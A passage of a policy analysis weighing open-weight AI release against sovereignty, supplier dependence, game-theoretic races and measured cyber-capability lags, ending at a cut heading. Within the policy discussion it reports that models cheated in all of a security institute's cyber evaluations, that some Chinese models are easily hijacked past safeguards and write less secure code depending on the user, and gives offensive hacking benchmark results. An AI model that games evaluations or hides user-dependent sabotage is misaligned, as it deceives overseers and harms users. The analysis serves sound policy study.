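The sovereignty argument for releasing open weights begins with unequal access to hardware. Companies in the United States and China control most of the machines that train large models, and most governments could not build a competitive model at a price they would accept. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud data centres and only 30 of those offered GPUs. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that open weights are one of the few ways other countries can get an AI system under their own control.

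A health ministry that wants a model to summarise patient records in a language with few speakers may be unable to send those records to a company abroad, and commercial models may handle the language badly. If a model's weights are published, the ministry can train it further on local text and run it on its own computers. Training a model from scratch is much harder. South Korea's A.X K1, which has 519 billion parameters, took about 73 days to train on as many as 1,536 high-end GPUs. Uganda, which has built a national model on Alibaba's open Qwen, probably could not afford that.

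The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an article by one of the people who compiled the count, analyses the data as of January 2026, which covers 139 projects, 50 of them for language models. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclosed their method, 19 built on existing open weights, 17 started from scratch and 4 did both, so 23 (58 per cent) used weights somebody else had published. The other ten did not disclose their method, so the share of all 50 could be anywhere from 46 to 66 per cent.

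This supports the argument fairly well, with some reservations. Seventeen projects trained models without anyone else's weights, but CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that all of these models are far behind the frontier and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. Such models can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, which Switzerland trained from scratch, and the adapted version translates confidential documents better than Meta's Llama Scout. We also can't tell from the count what the other 23 projects would have done without open weights. Some might have rented a closed model, and others might have trained a weaker one or given up.

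Most of these governments built on models that few people consider dangerous. Llama accounted for 14 of the 36 disclosed uses of a base model, Mistral's models for 7, Google's Gemma for 6 and Qwen for 5. A tiered release system like the one Özcan and colleagues propose would probably allow all of them. The sovereignty argument is therefore a strong objection to a general ban on open weights, but a much weaker one to withholding the few models that can attack browsers or help make pathogens. It is stronger for a government that wants a model to defend its own networks, because that work requires the same skills that worry everyone else.

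### Depending on whoever publishes next

Downloaded weights free a government from one supplier's servers, but it still needs someone to publish the next version. Chatham House, the London think tank, considers foreign open models significantly better for middle powers than foreign closed ones, while warning that they can still create dependence. Supply can change quickly. Consensus Drift points out that Meta judged Muse Spark unsuitable for open release in its original form, which worried governments whose projects used Llama. (Meta has since announced plans to open a later version.)

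CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* listed 21 national projects to train AI models from scratch in June 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. CNAS attributes the growth to fear of losing access to foreign providers. If governments trusted open weights to keep coming, fewer of them would pay to train inferior models of their own. However, most of the new national models add to the supply of open weights for other countries. In CNAS's January data, 43 of the 50 projects had released open weights or promised to.

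Reliance on Chinese developers is the more sensitive problem. Before 2025, Qwen appeared in one national project, in Singapore. By mid-2026, Chinese developers were involved in projects in six countries, including the United Arab Emirates, a close American partner on AI. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites independent tests that found Chinese models far easier than American ones to hijack or persuade to ignore their safeguards. Several Chinese models also write less secure code depending on who the user is.

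Running an open-weight model locally prevents its developer from reading the user's data or cutting off access, but it doesn't remove behaviors the model learned in training. For many poorer countries, the alternative is an American closed model, whose training data is also undisclosed and whose developer can read users' data and cut off access.

### Models that disappear

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered restrictions that took two of Anthropic's strongest models offline worldwide for 18 days. R Street calls this proof that Washington has a "kill switch", and thinks the order damaged the government's aim of getting the world to use American AI. A hospital or bank that had built its software on those models lost them through no fault of its own. Customers can also lose a model when a company retires an old version, raises the price or stops serving their country.

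Nobody can withdraw weights that a user already holds, and the user can keep the model running when a data centre or undersea cable fails. Brookings adds that a model running inside a machine avoids the delay of sending data to the cloud and back, which matters for navigating an electric car or a search-and-rescue drone.

Users who rent access to a large open model still depend on a hosting company, but if it stops serving them, they can get the same model from another host, which customers of a closed model often can't do.

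This independence lets governments avoid a supplier's conditions as well as its outages. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) observes that the American government can run gpt-oss on isolated classified networks without dealing with OpenAI or negotiating a usage policy. When Anthropic tried to enforce its policy on government use, the result was a legal fight. Avoiding such disputes is a strong reason for a defence ministry to prefer open weights. The same independence should worry anyone who hopes that AI companies will refuse to let armies use their models in autonomous weapons, because a company can't withhold a model from an army that already has the weights.

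The main objection to the argument from withdrawal is that it relies on the same permanence that makes release dangerous. Nobody can take a released model away from a hospital or from a ransomware gang. Less drastic measures could also make access reliable, such as longer notice before a model closes or contracts with several suppliers. CNAS recommends that Washington make foreign access to American AI more predictable, and CNAS (2026) argued earlier that American companies can usually offer foreign customers a more resilient service than domestic alternatives can. Promises of reliable access might have satisfied most customers before June 2026, but they are probably less convincing now, since a supplier can't promise that its government won't intervene.

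### The competition for developers

American policy has treated open weights as a source of international influence since July 2025. The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) states that open models could become worldwide standards in some areas of business and research, and therefore have "geostrategic value". It leaves the decision to publish to the developer and promises to create a supportive environment by making it easier for start-ups and academics to rent computing power, expanding a national programme that gives researchers access to AI resources, and encouraging small businesses to adopt open models. The plan's passage on open models attaches no safety conditions to release.

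The worry is that programmers will use open models whether or not American companies publish any. R Street imagines developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi who won't wait for Washington to settle its access rules. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the order against Anthropic, and its founder publicly lamented the sudden restriction of certain frontier models. Once a programmer has built tools around a model and learned its quirks, switching takes work. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) describes the American plan as an attempt to reverse the spread of Chinese models among countries that want more control over their technology.

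One version of this argument concerns safety rather than market share. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, because it will otherwise cede the field to China. Suppose a careful developer withholds a model that it has tested and fitted with some safeguards, and people who would have used it download a rival's model instead. The rival's model may be less tested and may refuse nothing, like GLM-5.2 in SaferAI's trial. Withholding the safer model would then have made the average model in use more dangerous. This is probably the best reason for a safety-minded company to publish, though it holds only if a comparable model is available.

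The evidence is mixed on whether the shift to Chinese models has happened. The Manhattan Institute describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open-weight AI, and they make nearly all the best large open models. But CNAS found that three-fifths of the foreign base models in national projects were still American in mid-2026. That figure may lag behind the shift, because governments are slow to change models and many of them chose Llama when it was the obvious option.

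It is less clear what China gains when a foreigner downloads one of its models. Under a permissive licence the user owes the developer no money, and a model on an isolated computer sends nothing back to China. The developer gets prestige and perhaps some paying customers for its hosted service. China may also gain influence over technical standards and over what the model will discuss. That influence could be important, but it is hard to measure, and supporters of release rarely try.

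The argument also sets no level of danger at which a country should stop publishing models. Officials in Beijing can make it about American models as easily as officials in Washington can make it about Chinese ones.

### China's stated policy

China's official position combines openness with control. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) calls for cross-border open-source communities with secure platforms, a compliance system and technical safety guidelines. It favours the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources" but doesn't define what is sensitive. It separately recommends tiered management of AI risks and ways to trace the use of AI services, to prevent misuse. A month later, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) also made a flourishing open-source ecosystem part of domestic policy.

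At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (Xi, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, 2026). He also said AI must be "secure and controllable" and always under human control, with laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse. He objected to countries overstretching the idea of national security in AI, which was probably a complaint about American restrictions. The same day, Chinese government departments published an action plan for international cooperation that includes promoting open-source development (Shanghai Municipal Government, *China to step up global cooperation on AI*, 2026).

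Xi didn't explain how to keep a model controllable after a foreign army or criminal group downloads it. The two demands are compatible if China publishes only models it considers harmless, which the word "non-sensitive" allows. R Street sees signs that Beijing may restrict foreign access to its most advanced models, and in October 2026 China drafted export controls on some AI technologies.

R Street concludes that if Chinese developers stopped releasing their best models openly, American open models would matter even more, as perhaps the only ones that neither government controls. One could also argue that this would strengthen the case for withholding American models, because people denied one would have nothing equally good to download and would be delayed for longer.

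### Antitrust protection in return for weights

The Manhattan Institute has proposed a way to increase American open-weight releases. The leading American laboratories want Congress to exempt them from some antitrust law so they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft of their models and distillation (training a rival model on their outputs). Under the proposal, a laboratory that used this exemption would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

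The schedule would let software firms plan around the next American release, which they can't do now because American companies publish weights when it suits them. Chinese models are also cheaper, since many hosting companies offer the same weights and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Regular American releases would bring the same competition to American models.

The proposal has more in common with tiered release than its title suggests, because every release depends on an evaluation. It also has the same unsolved problem of where to set the threshold. Timing would be difficult too. The best Chinese open model is about three months behind the leading closed models, so an American laboratory that published year-old models would attract few developers. If it published three-month-old models, it would lose much of the income from its closed models, and testers would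 have little time. Laboratories might decide that permission to cooperate isn't worth the lost income.

### Where people go when access closes

Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models can make AI use harder to supervise. If governments cut off access without offering a substitute, Gomes expects some people to use models through informal channels, others to depend more on foreign cloud companies, and others to move to providers outside Western regulation. Regulators would then see less of what people do with AI, and the danger might barely decrease.

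The evidence that access limits push people towards less supervised tools is mostly indirect. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in under a year, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using forbidden AI tools. These cases show that people evade restrictions on chips and public chatbots. Neither involves weights that a developer declined to publish, which are harder to obtain because they have never left the developer's servers. People who run open models at home are already unsupervised, so closing that route could push some of them towards hosted services that keep logs. Gomes accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and claims only that displacement may cancel the gain.

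As an alternative, Gomes would control the chips that run the models. A proposal called FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees) would put a security processor in a tamper-proof enclosure on each AI chip. The processor could prove simple facts about the chip's work, for instance that a training run stayed below a given amount of computing, without revealing the model or its data. Gomes suggests starting with three rules:

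- Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set size.
- The most capable models run only on registered installations, which prevents unauthorised copying.
- Chips report regularly that they comply, and lose some of their performance if they miss a report.

An international body, loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check the records and investigate anomalies.

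Chips already in use would mostly escape these rules for years, as Gomes acknowledges. Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC would also have to cooperate. Current methods for running a model in a protected part of a processor mostly work on ordinary processors, which run models about twelve times slower than GPUs. The scheme would also do little about small models, which people can run on laptops.

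The rule about registered installations conflicts with the title of Gomes's paper. A model that runs only where a regulator has registered it is not open-weight in the usual sense, because most people who download it can't use it. So for the most capable models, the scheme is a form of restricted release.

The reporting rule also creates a problem for anyone who wants open weights as protection against sudden withdrawal, because whoever can slow down a chip that misses its report can also slow down the hospital or ministry that owns it. Gomes would require several parties to approve any slowdown, much as some nuclear weapons need codes from more than one person, and would let independent auditors inspect a permanent log. Rival governments would still have to agree on whose approval is needed.

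## The case that no state can restrict release alone

A third group of writers doubts that one country's decision changes what the rest of the world can download, an assumption shared by the arguments for and against publishing weights. Developers in several countries can build a strong model, and once any one of them publishes a model that is good enough, everyone has access to its capabilities. If these writers are right, restricting release in either the United States or China would do little to limit access as long as a company in the other country can still publish.

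### The earliest publisher

Take one particular ability, such as finding unknown flaws in web browsers, and suppose that n developers will sooner or later publish a model that has it. Write T₁ for developer 1's release date, T₂ for developer 2's, and so on. The ability becomes generally available on the date

T = min(T₁, T₂, ..., Tₙ).

Suppose three developers would publish open-weight models with the same ability 4, 7 and 12 months from now. If the slowest waits another year, the ability still becomes available in month 4. If the earliest waits another 6 months, its own release moves to month 10, but the second developer still publishes in month 7, so the ability arrives only three months later than it would have. A developer can delay availability only if it would have been the first to publish, and then by at most its lead over the second.

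Economists call something with this structure a weakest-link public good, which Brooks defines as one whose total quantity equals the smallest individual contribution. Brooks credits the idea to a 1983 paper by Jack Hirshleifer. In Hirshleifer's example, each inhabitant of a low-lying island builds a stretch of the sea wall, and the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods.

Even quite reliable restraint adds up to little when many developers have to show it. If five developers each hold back with probability 0.9, independently of each other, the chance that all of them hold back is

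0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

So there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one publishes. For a 90 per cent chance that all five hold back, each would have to be about 98 per cent reliable.

Developers can release a dangerous model even if none of them is reckless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of agents who all want the common good and can each take some step alone. If each acts on its own judgement, somebody takes the step more often than is best, because one agent who overestimates the benefits is enough. For example, five careful laboratories could assess the same dangerous model, and the one that most underestimated the danger would publish it.

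The figure of 0.59 assumes that the five developers decide independently, which is doubtful here. The nine developers of the leading large open models are all Chinese, and Beijing could stop all nine with one decision. If a single government decides for all five developers and holds back with probability 0.9, the chance of universal restraint is 0.9. With two such governments, it is 0.81. This is why the argument is usually about states, although companies publish the models. It also means that the least restrictive publisher can change. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have expected a Chinese clampdown since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but the releases have continued.

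The case that no state can restrict release alone should count only publishers that can develop capable models themselves. In June 2026 the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. This added a publisher but probably gave attackers little they couldn't already get from Qwen.

An individual adversary may also get the ability before T by stealing weights, training on a hosted model's outputs or renting access through an intermediary. Commey treats these routes the same way, counting only the earliest arrival. If three independent routes would each take three years on average, and each route's chance of success stays constant over time, the first success comes after one year on average. R1 opened another such route, and Commey concludes that it shortened whatever advantage the United States could get from withholding models on its own.

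### When a rival's promise would help

Two states might together be able to delay the release of an open-weight model, even if neither could do so alone. That depends on what each would do if it trusted the other.

Suppose states A and B can each publish a dangerous model. If only one publishes, programmers around the world adopt its model, so it gains 4 units of influence and its rival loses 4. If both publish, these effects cancel out. Once either has published, criminals can use the weights, and both states suffer the same harm regardless of whose model it was.

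| State A | State B | Payoffs (A, B) if the harm is 2 | Payoffs (A, B) if the harm is 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withholds | Withholds | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Publishes | Withholds | 2, −6 | −6, −14 |
| Withholds | Publishes | −6, 2 | −14, −6 |
| Publishes | Publishes | −2, −2 | −10, −10 |

When the harm is 2, A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by publishing, whether or not B does. It gets 2 instead of 0 if B withholds, and −2 instead of −6 if B publishes. B is in the same position, so both publish and each gets −2, although each would have got 0 if both had withheld.

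When the harm is 10, A does best by matching B. If B publishes, A gets −10 by publishing and −14 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and −6 by publishing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Hunters catch the stag only if all of them stay at their posts, so a hunter who expects the others to leave does better by chasing a hare. Weakest-link problems often have this form. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg find that these problems can have several equilibria even when the participants are alike, so a group can get stuck in a bad one.

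With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the harm exceeds the 4 units of influence. If a model does more good than harm, the game is neither, because both states are better off when both publish. The US and Chinese governments probably see most open models this way, so they would have no reason to agree to withhold them.

Whether assurances can help depends on which game the states are playing. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would publish even if it believed B's promise to withhold, so a promise is useless unless something changes the payoffs. Penalties or the prospect of future dealings could change them. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that when players meet repeatedly, the threat of retaliation and the promise of reciprocity can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt. Developers release new models every few months,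 so governments would have many chances to retaliate or reciprocate, though retaliation cannot recall weights that are already out.

In the stag hunt, an assurance can be enough even if A doesn't fully believe it. When the harm is 10, A does better by withholding if it thinks B is more than 40 per cent likely to withhold. When the harm is 5, that figure rises to 80 per cent. Trust is harder with more publishers, because all of them have to withhold. If A faced nine independent publishers instead of one, each 90 per cent likely to withhold, the chance that all nine would do so would be 39 per cent, slightly too low even when the harm is 10.

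### Races to build and decisions to publish

Most of the game theory on AI rivalry is about building very powerful systems, and it doesn't fully apply to publishing them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It assumes that each state values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that slows down for safety loses ground, and both cut safety to the minimum. But publishing a model also raises the rival's capability. If the model helps both states equally, and each minds the rival's gain as much as it values its own, neither gains from publishing it. Military rivalry is a reason to train models quickly and keep the weights secret. States that let their companies publish usually want something else, such as customers, influence or a way to undercut the leader.

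Two papers argue that even the race to build is not a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 each if neither state races, 2 each if both do, and 0 for holding back alone. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1, because of risks such as preventive war and loss of control, and the payoff for racing alone to 3, because a lead may not allow the winner to dominate. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is only narrowly true, because racing alone now ties with mutual restraint and racing still never does worse than holding back. The payoff for racing alone would have to fall below 3 before a state preferred restraint, and then only if its rival also held back.

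*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) gives mutual restraint a much bigger advantage. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will, so even very imperfect checks on compliance could be enough. This result depends on the paper's assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which makes the race extremely dangerous for everyone. A model that writes browser attacks is much less dangerous, so a state would need more confidence that its rival will hold back before doing so itself.

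*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates how much danger would keep two states in an agreement. If winning the race is worth about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power, and the state that defects first has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning, a perceived 10 per cent chance of catastrophe could be enough. As a rough check, if losing is worth nothing, defecting is worth at most 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 times the existing balance of power, and a 10 per cent chance of losing everything reduces that to about 1.01.

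All these numbers are invented for illustration. Only their order matters, and governments may see that order differently from the people who write the papers.

### Agreement first

People who accept the earliest-publisher argument disagree about what to do next. Some want to start with an agreement. In *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (The Wire China, 2026), Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper propose a technical working group in which American and Chinese experts would meet regularly, with input from the leading developers, and might eventually write shared standards for high-risk open models. They think open weights are an unusually good place to start because researchers anywhere can download a model and test it without trusting its developer. They also see a shared interest, since a serious incident involving an open model could turn the public in both countries against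 all open models.

Rostoum, in *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, reasons similarly about the worst cases. A scenario catastrophic enough to justify real caution is also one that neither country can responsibly try to solve alone, and the Chinese Communist Party has too much to lose to unleash an AI-designed pathogen deliberately. If Beijing agrees, pathogens are a stag hunt. American and Chinese participants in a dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University have explored a similarly narrow idea in Brookings' *AI Risks from Non-State Actors*, namely whether their governments could coordinate against misuse by groups that neither controls. (How far official talks have got is a separate question.)

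The two states may have different incentives to publish. Loke and Casper acknowledge that Chinese policymakers value open models partly because they weaken American chip controls, a benefit the United States does not get from publishing. If that benefit is large enough, publishing could be Beijing's best choice whatever Washington does, and American assurances would not change Beijing's decision. Such assurances would be more useful for abilities that frighten both governments, such as making pathogens, than for general programming skill.

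### Controlling chips and copying

A state can also try to delay its rival's release date. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei takes this position, urging the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling and industrial-scale distillation. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the strongest models and use them for military superiority or repression, which could happen whether or not anyone publishes the weights. The most dangerous model might be one that a company trained in secret and gave only to the Chinese army.

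Amodei expects chip controls to also help indirectly with misuse, by making it harder to train models beyond the reach of American law. The controls push back the other side's T, which a state can't do by restricting its own companies. They have no effect on models that are already trained. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

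Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that chip controls have failed. Over three years of tightening restrictions, the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed. Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 per cent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, to about 61 per cent of usage among its top models. The controls didn't stop China, but they may still have had some effect, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be with unlimited chips. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that export controls can gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

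A state can also set conditions on access to its market. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests that the United States could admit any model, including Chinese open-weight ones, that passes tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. The United States could do this alone, and it would give foreign developers a commercial reason to test their models. But criminals and foreign armies could still download a model that failed, because they don't need access to the American market.

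Amodei also wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, and accepts that these would have to be global, with China taking part. So even on his argument, a state that acts alone on chips would still need an agreement with other states to deal with misuse.

### Preparing for the day of release

A third response is to assume that dangerous capabilities will spread and prepare before they do. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, recommends making the most of "adaptation buffers". *Helen Toner*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, defines these as the time between when a capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely accessible. During that time, software companies could fix flaws and laboratories that sell synthetic DNA could tighten their checks on customers.

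Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, reach a similar conclusion from the number of developers. The more of them there are, the less feasible it becomes to control which systems exist and how they spread, and such controls also block beneficial uses. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds a comparison with nuclear weapons. Nonproliferation has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it was enforceable at all only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Weights have no such physical bottleneck once someone has published them. (Supporters of chip controls would say that chips play this role earlier on.)

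A state can prepare without any other state's consent. The United States has started some of this work. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that passes software flaws found by AI to the people who can fix them. But Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly the flaws are fixed.

Preparation works badly where defence is much slower than attack. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. A buffer of a few months would barely help with that, though it is more useful for browsers, which their makers can update in days.

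### Loosening rules to keep up

The earliest-publisher argument is often used to justify deregulation. If foreign companies will publish anyway, the argument goes, domestic rules only put domestic companies at a disadvantage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it leaves every country less safe. US President Trump revoked the previous administration's AI order, calling it a threat to American leadership. China's final 2023 rules for generative AI dropped a licensing requirement that was in the draft. Each government can point to the other's speed as a reason to loosen its own rules, and both then face more dangerous systems with fewer protections.

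Abiri disputes three assumptions behind sacrificing safety for speed. First, Abiri argues that speed does not produce a lasting lead. The measured performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, so a country would be giving up safety for an advantage that soon disappears. Abiri also argues that regulation does not slow innovation much, because clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and investors. The evidence for this comes largely from environmental regulation, which may be a poor guide to a field that changes every few months. Finally, Abiri argues that deregulation does not improve national security, because it makes propaganda, biological weapons and eventually uncontrollable AI more likely.

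Graylin and Rosenwasser add that American restraint wouldn't be one-sided, because China already regulates AI. Developers there had filed more than 700 generative models with the authorities by the end of 2025. This is good evidence that China has rules, but it is less relevant to open weights, because the rules cover public services within China and haven't stopped companies from publishing models worldwide.

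Abiri's point about short-lived leads also weakens the case for withholding weights. If rivals catch up within months, a country gains little by racing ahead, but it can't keep an ability out of circulation for long by withholding its own models either. So the argument best supports rules that protect a country whatever its rivals do. For example, checking orders for synthetic DNA makes an attack harder even if the attacker uses a foreign model, while a ban on publishing weights protects people only until someone else publishes similar ones.

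### What a few months can buy

Delaying access to an ability by a few months may still be worthwhile. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model a laboratory that chooses when to give a new AI system to defenders and when to give it to everyone. In their model, defenders benefit from being ahead of attackers, and a stronger system that both sides receive at once may not help them at all. Giving it to defenders first provides a protective head start, which the laboratory has to weigh against the drawbacks of a later public release.

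Commey works out how likely such a head start is. Suppose defenders finish putting protections in place at an average rate of μ per year, adversaries obtain a substitute at a rate of λ per year, and the public release comes after τ years. The chance that the defenders finish before either event is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Commey's illustrative values are μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, so defenders need about five months on average and adversaries a little over a year. With these values, a two-week window, like the one Z.ai used for GLM-5.3, succeeds 9 per cent of the time, a three-month window 42 per cent and a six-month window 60 per cent. No window succeeds more than 72 per cent of the time, because adversaries sometimes finish first however long the developer waits.

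In a more pessimistic example, defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months. A one-year window then succeeds only 11 per cent of the time, and lengthening it hardly helps. Nobody has measured the real rates, but the formula shows why a delay needs a plan for using it. Halving the time hospitals take to install fixes could help more than doubling the window.

A unilateral delay also works only when the developer is ahead of open models. Anthropic or OpenAI can delay the spread of an ability that no open model yet has, until somebody publishes an equivalent. But Amazon's Ergo trailed Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in general capability. If Amazon had kept Ergo's weights private, people who could already run K3.1 Pro would have lost very little.

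## Whom withholding delays, and by how long

Keeping a model's weights private delays other people only until they can get something about as good. For many of them, that will be the next strong open-weight model, so the delay depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones, which several groups now measure. It also depends on who is being delayed, because a spy agency, a petty criminal and a hospital have different ways of getting a substitute.

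### Four to seven months

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published the most detailed public measurement of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute tested two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for closed models that did about as well. The lag is the time between the release of an open model and that of the comparable closed model.

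The first test had 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws, attacking websites, breaking ciphers and working out what a compiled program does. AISI graded them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suited a technical person with little security experience, 25 needed one to three years in the field, 19 needed three to ten years, and 8 needed more. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

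The second test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold inside the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the leaders at hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro's lag on this test must therefore be longer than seven months, so AISI's headline range of four to seven months understates it.

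AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The lag has probably shrunk, but outsiders can't check by how much because, as Commey points out, AISI hasn't published the 2025 results model by model.

The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. That comparison flatters V4-Pro, since its cheap runs didn't get very far. AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved:

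| Pair | Closed model, per task | Open model, per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 44 with V4-Pro, so a model that usually fails may still be good enough. AISI didn't run the open models through their developers' own services, so its real costs may have differed. The figures also leave out hardware, staff and the work of getting into the network.

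The study has other limits. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the study probably underestimates them slightly. The simulated network has no defenders, and nothing happens when the attacker sets off an alarm. When a model stalls, AISI can't tell whether it lacks hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan. In separate work, AISI found that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, and that raising the compute limit changes how capable they look. AISI also warned against using the result as a forecast. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large jumps in April, and in July nobody knew how soon an open model would match them.

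### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's Kimi K3 didn't match them. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), four days before the weights came out. Besides The Last Ones, they used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws to exploit in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The score reflects how far the model gets with each flaw, from crashing the program to making it run any code the attacker chooses. The table adds the closed models' average ExploitBench score from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

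| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models (average) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 finished The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models managed six and seven. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody has given it a way in.

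These results are preliminary. K3's overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench, because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. The institutes also switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack, so the practical difference for a criminal choosing between K3 and a closed model on general sale was smaller than the difference in the table.

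K3 also shows that a lag in months is an incomplete measure. It did better than GLM-5.2, which was about level with models from the previous winter, so K3 was probably no more than eight months behind and perhaps only five. Yet the leading closed models could turn about half of the flaws into complete attacks, and K3 couldn't do this with any of them. Withholding a model for a few months matters much more just after a jump like April's than when progress is slow.

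Open models have since caught up with that jump. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) compared Moonshot's newer model with one that Anthropic released in June. The two did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so people could download a comparable model about five months after Mythos 5 came out. AISI thinks the lag has stayed broadly the same while downloadable models have become more capable.

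Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that the new networks have basic protections such as real-time antivirus. On one of them, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, which is far too few attempts to tell which model is better. K3.1 Pro also completed a harder version once, and neither model completed the hardest network. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack with K3.1 Pro cost about $42. Anthropic had stronger models than Mythos 5 by then, so the lag behind Anthropic's best may be longer.

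### Why the estimates differ

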